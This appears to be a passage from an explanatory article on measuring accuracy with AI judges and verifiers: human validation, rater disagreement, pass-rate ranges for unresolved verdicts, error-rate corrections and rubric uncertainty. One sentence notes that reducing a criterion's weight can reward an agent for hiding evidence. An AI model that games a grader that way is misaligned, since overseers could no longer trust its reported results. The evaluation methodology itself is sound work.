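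Saeed and Razniewski validated their encyclopedia judge by showing a person its verdict and the same snippets it had seen. The high agreement they found is therefore evidence about how the judge reads snippets, though seeing the verdict may have made the person more likely to agree.

The hospital labels have a similar weakness. Three AI models produced them, mostly by majority vote, and clinicians checked 75 by reading the models' reports instead of the patients' records. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that this check wasn't fully independent. The clinicians agreed with all 46 labels on which the three models agreed, but if all three had missed the same blood test, the clinicians would probably have missed it too. Two of the labelling models were also among the sixteen systems tested, which may have raised their scores.

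A single human label can also hide disagreement between people. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-examined a test in which six people rated 400 notes describing changes to code. On nearly half of the notes, the ratings differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. An AI judge can seem to outperform people on such items, partly because selecting items where the raters disagreed makes them look unreliable. In a similar test of code summaries, a person who took the judge's place also appeared to outperform the other people.

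He and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for agreed and disputed items, alongside how well one person agrees with the rest. That comparison is useless if people hardly agree. *AltRA-Test* (2026) found that even a judge answering at random could then pass a test of whether it can replace a human rater. Some disputed items have several defensible ratings, as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out, so forcing one label onto them creates errors that aren't the grader's fault.

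### Reporting a range for unresolved cases

Suppose the log-reading grader now judges 200 new programs. It passes 130, fails 40 and withholds a verdict on 30. The shop could report any of three pass rates:

| Calculation | Pass rate | Assumption about the 30 unresolved programs |
|---|---|---|
| 130 of 170 decided | 76% | They are correct as often as the others |
| 130 of 200 | 65% | None is correct |
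| 160 of 200 | 80% | All are correct |

The 76% is misleading if the unresolved programs differ from the rest. Perhaps most of them have no island test because whoever wrote them forgot the islands, in which case far fewer than 76% of them will be correct. The 65% is a fair measure of how many programs the grader has shown to be correct, but as an estimate of how many are correct, it counts every unresolved program as incorrect. The 80% is only an upper limit. Unless the shop knows something about the unresolved programs, it should report the range from 65% to 80%, which assumes the 170 verdicts are right.

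The range matters most in comparisons between models. If a second model's programs get 140 passes, 55 fails and 5 withheld verdicts, its pass rate is 72% of decided cases and between 70% and 72.5% of all cases. The first model leads on decided cases, but either model could have the higher pass rate across all cases.

Checking some of the unresolved programs narrows the range. If an engineer checks ten and finds four correct, the range becomes 67% to 77%. Asking more AI models isn't a substitute for these checks. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that agreement among models doesn't establish the truth without some outside check.

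Invalid outputs raise the same problem. *AbstentionBench* (2025) leaves a response out of its accuracy figure if the judge returns anything except "correct" or "incorrect", while CliniCARE-Bench counts a missing verdict as wrong. Both rules are defensible, because the invalid output comes from the judge in AbstentionBench and from the system under test in CliniCARE-Bench. Either way, the report should give the number of cases affected.

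### Correcting for known error rates

The shop's original verifier passes 95% of correct programs and 30% of incorrect ones. Suppose it passes 69% of a new batch. If *s* is the share of the batch that is correct, then 0.69 = 0.95*s* + 0.30(1 − *s*). Solving for *s* gives:

(0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 60%

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. It rests on several assumptions:

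- The verifier's error rates are the same on this batch as on the labelled programs that supplied them. The share of correct programs can differ.
- The labels are right.
- The verifier passes correct programs clearly more often than incorrect ones. If the two rates are close, the division magnifies small errors.
- If the verifier can withhold a verdict, those cases count as "not passed" in both samples.

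The corrected figure is less precise than it looks. If the error rates were estimated from 100 correct and 100 incorrect programs, and the verifier then graded 1,000 new programs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 68%. Grading a million programs would narrow the interval only to 53–67%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that more automated verdicts can't remove the uncertainty from a small human-labelled sample.

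An engineer who labelled 200 random programs from the new batch would also get an interval of 53% to 67%, without using the verifier. Lee and colleagues tested several judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that human labels alone were more precise than the corrected estimate for every judge. On another benchmark, one judge was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise.

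A method called PPI++ combines the two sources. It starts with the engineer's pass rate on the 200 random programs, then adjusts it by comparing the verifier's pass rate on the whole batch with its pass rate on those 200. For the shop, this would narrow the interval to about 55% to 65%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested methods of this kind in simulations with human labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of cases.

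### When a stronger model changes the error rates

Using one set of labels for many models saves labelling work, but a verifier's error rates can change with the model it grades. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models checked one another's answers. One verifier wrongly accepted 32% of the incorrect maths answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a much stronger one. The stronger models' mistakes were harder to spot because their reasoning was more consistent. Verifiers may also be more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. Every verifier was in *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images.

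Suppose the shop switches to a model that is still right 60% of the time but makes subtler mistakes, so that 50% of its incorrect programs pass. The verifier now passes 77% of its programs. Correcting with the old 30% pass rate for incorrect programs gives 72%, an apparent improvement of 12 points even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. Sometimes the corrected rate is impossible. For example, a pass rate of 97% would give a corrected rate of 103%, which suggests that the old error rates no longer apply.

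Reusing a judge's error rates from one model's answers on another's can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but a correction that used the judge's error rates on one model's answers for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval well below zero. The judge's J (Youden's index) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the gap at about 15 points.

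Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. A large difference is a good reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but sharing them can be unsafe even when the difference is small. On maths questions, the difference in J could have been zero, yet correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost level.

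Error rates can also depend on the kind of work. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of the records but 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that produces longer records would look worse than it is.

Ameur and colleagues prefer to have people audit a random sample of each agent's cases, chosen with known probabilities. If people audit one case in ten, each error they find counts for ten. In a partly simulated test with four agents, reusing one pair of error rates gave estimates that were off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials. Random audits kept the average error for each agent below 0.3 points. If people can't audit some kinds of case, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range, as for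 unresolved verdicts.

The shop should fix the number of audits in advance. In simulations that recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every case, the interval contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of runs.

### Uncertainty in rubric verdicts

A rubric score can hide a judge's uncertainty about some criteria. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, put each criterion to the judge in six differently worded prompts. If five of the six answers are "met", the average is 0.83, which is 0.17 away from a unanimous "met". They compare this gap with the gaps between the judge's averages and the right answers in about 2,000 labelled judgments. If 30% of those gaps were at least as large, the criterion gets a weight of about 0.3. A criterion with unanimous answers gets a weight of 1. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1.

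If new judgments resemble the labelled ones, the method guarantees that at most 5% of judgments will be both right and given an unscaled weight of 0.05 or less, and the same holds for any other percentage and its matching weight. The guarantee doesn't limit how often a wrong verdict gets a high weight. For example, a judge might accept an agent's message "Your flight has been booked" under all six prompts, and the criterion would then get full weight although the message can't settle it. Reducing a criterion's weight also partly removes it from the score, so, like skipping the criterion, it can reward an agent for hiding evidence.

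Qi and colleagues look for uncertainty in the judge's written reasoning, for example by checking how many of its steps agree with its verdict. On three of Indeed's factual criteria, sending the least certain 18% to 23% of verdicts to a person would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors. But the method did worse than chance at detecting text that promised too much, so a builder has to test it on each criterion. On public tests, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers were almost useless for measuring uncertainty, because nearly all were above 0.999.

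Confidence intervals for an overall rubric score usually account only for which questions were sampled. Rao and Callison-Burch scored OpenAI's research agent on 65 questions. The score was 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, with an interval of 57% to 67%, and 77% with Gemini 3 Flash. That interval doesn't account for the judge's errors, which may well be the larger source of uncertainty.

Reports should also give the share of unresolved verdicts for each criterion. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), most of the AI judges' withheld verdicts came from one set of dialogues, and nearly all of those concerned a single criterion, how well the chatbot recovered from errors. An overall percentage would hide a problem that rewriting one criterion might fix.

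### A sample report

For the 200 programs, the shop's report could read:

> We asked whether each of 200 programs written by our new model returns the right charge for the twelve orders on the shop's checklist. The grader read only the programs' test logs from 3 December. It passed 130 programs, failed 40 and reached no verdict on 30 (15%). If its verdicts are right, between 65% and 80% of the programs are correct. On 300 labelled logs from our previous model, the grader was wrong on 5.6% of the clear cases it decided, and it gave a verdict on 40% of the logs that couldn't settle the question. We have not corrected the results for these errors because we have not measured the error rates on the new model's programs. An engineer could measure them by running a random 100 of the 200 programs on all twelve orders. Of the 30 unresolved programs, 24 lack only a test of the £20 order to Orkney,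 so running that order would settle them. The logs of the other six break off early, so we need to run their tests again.
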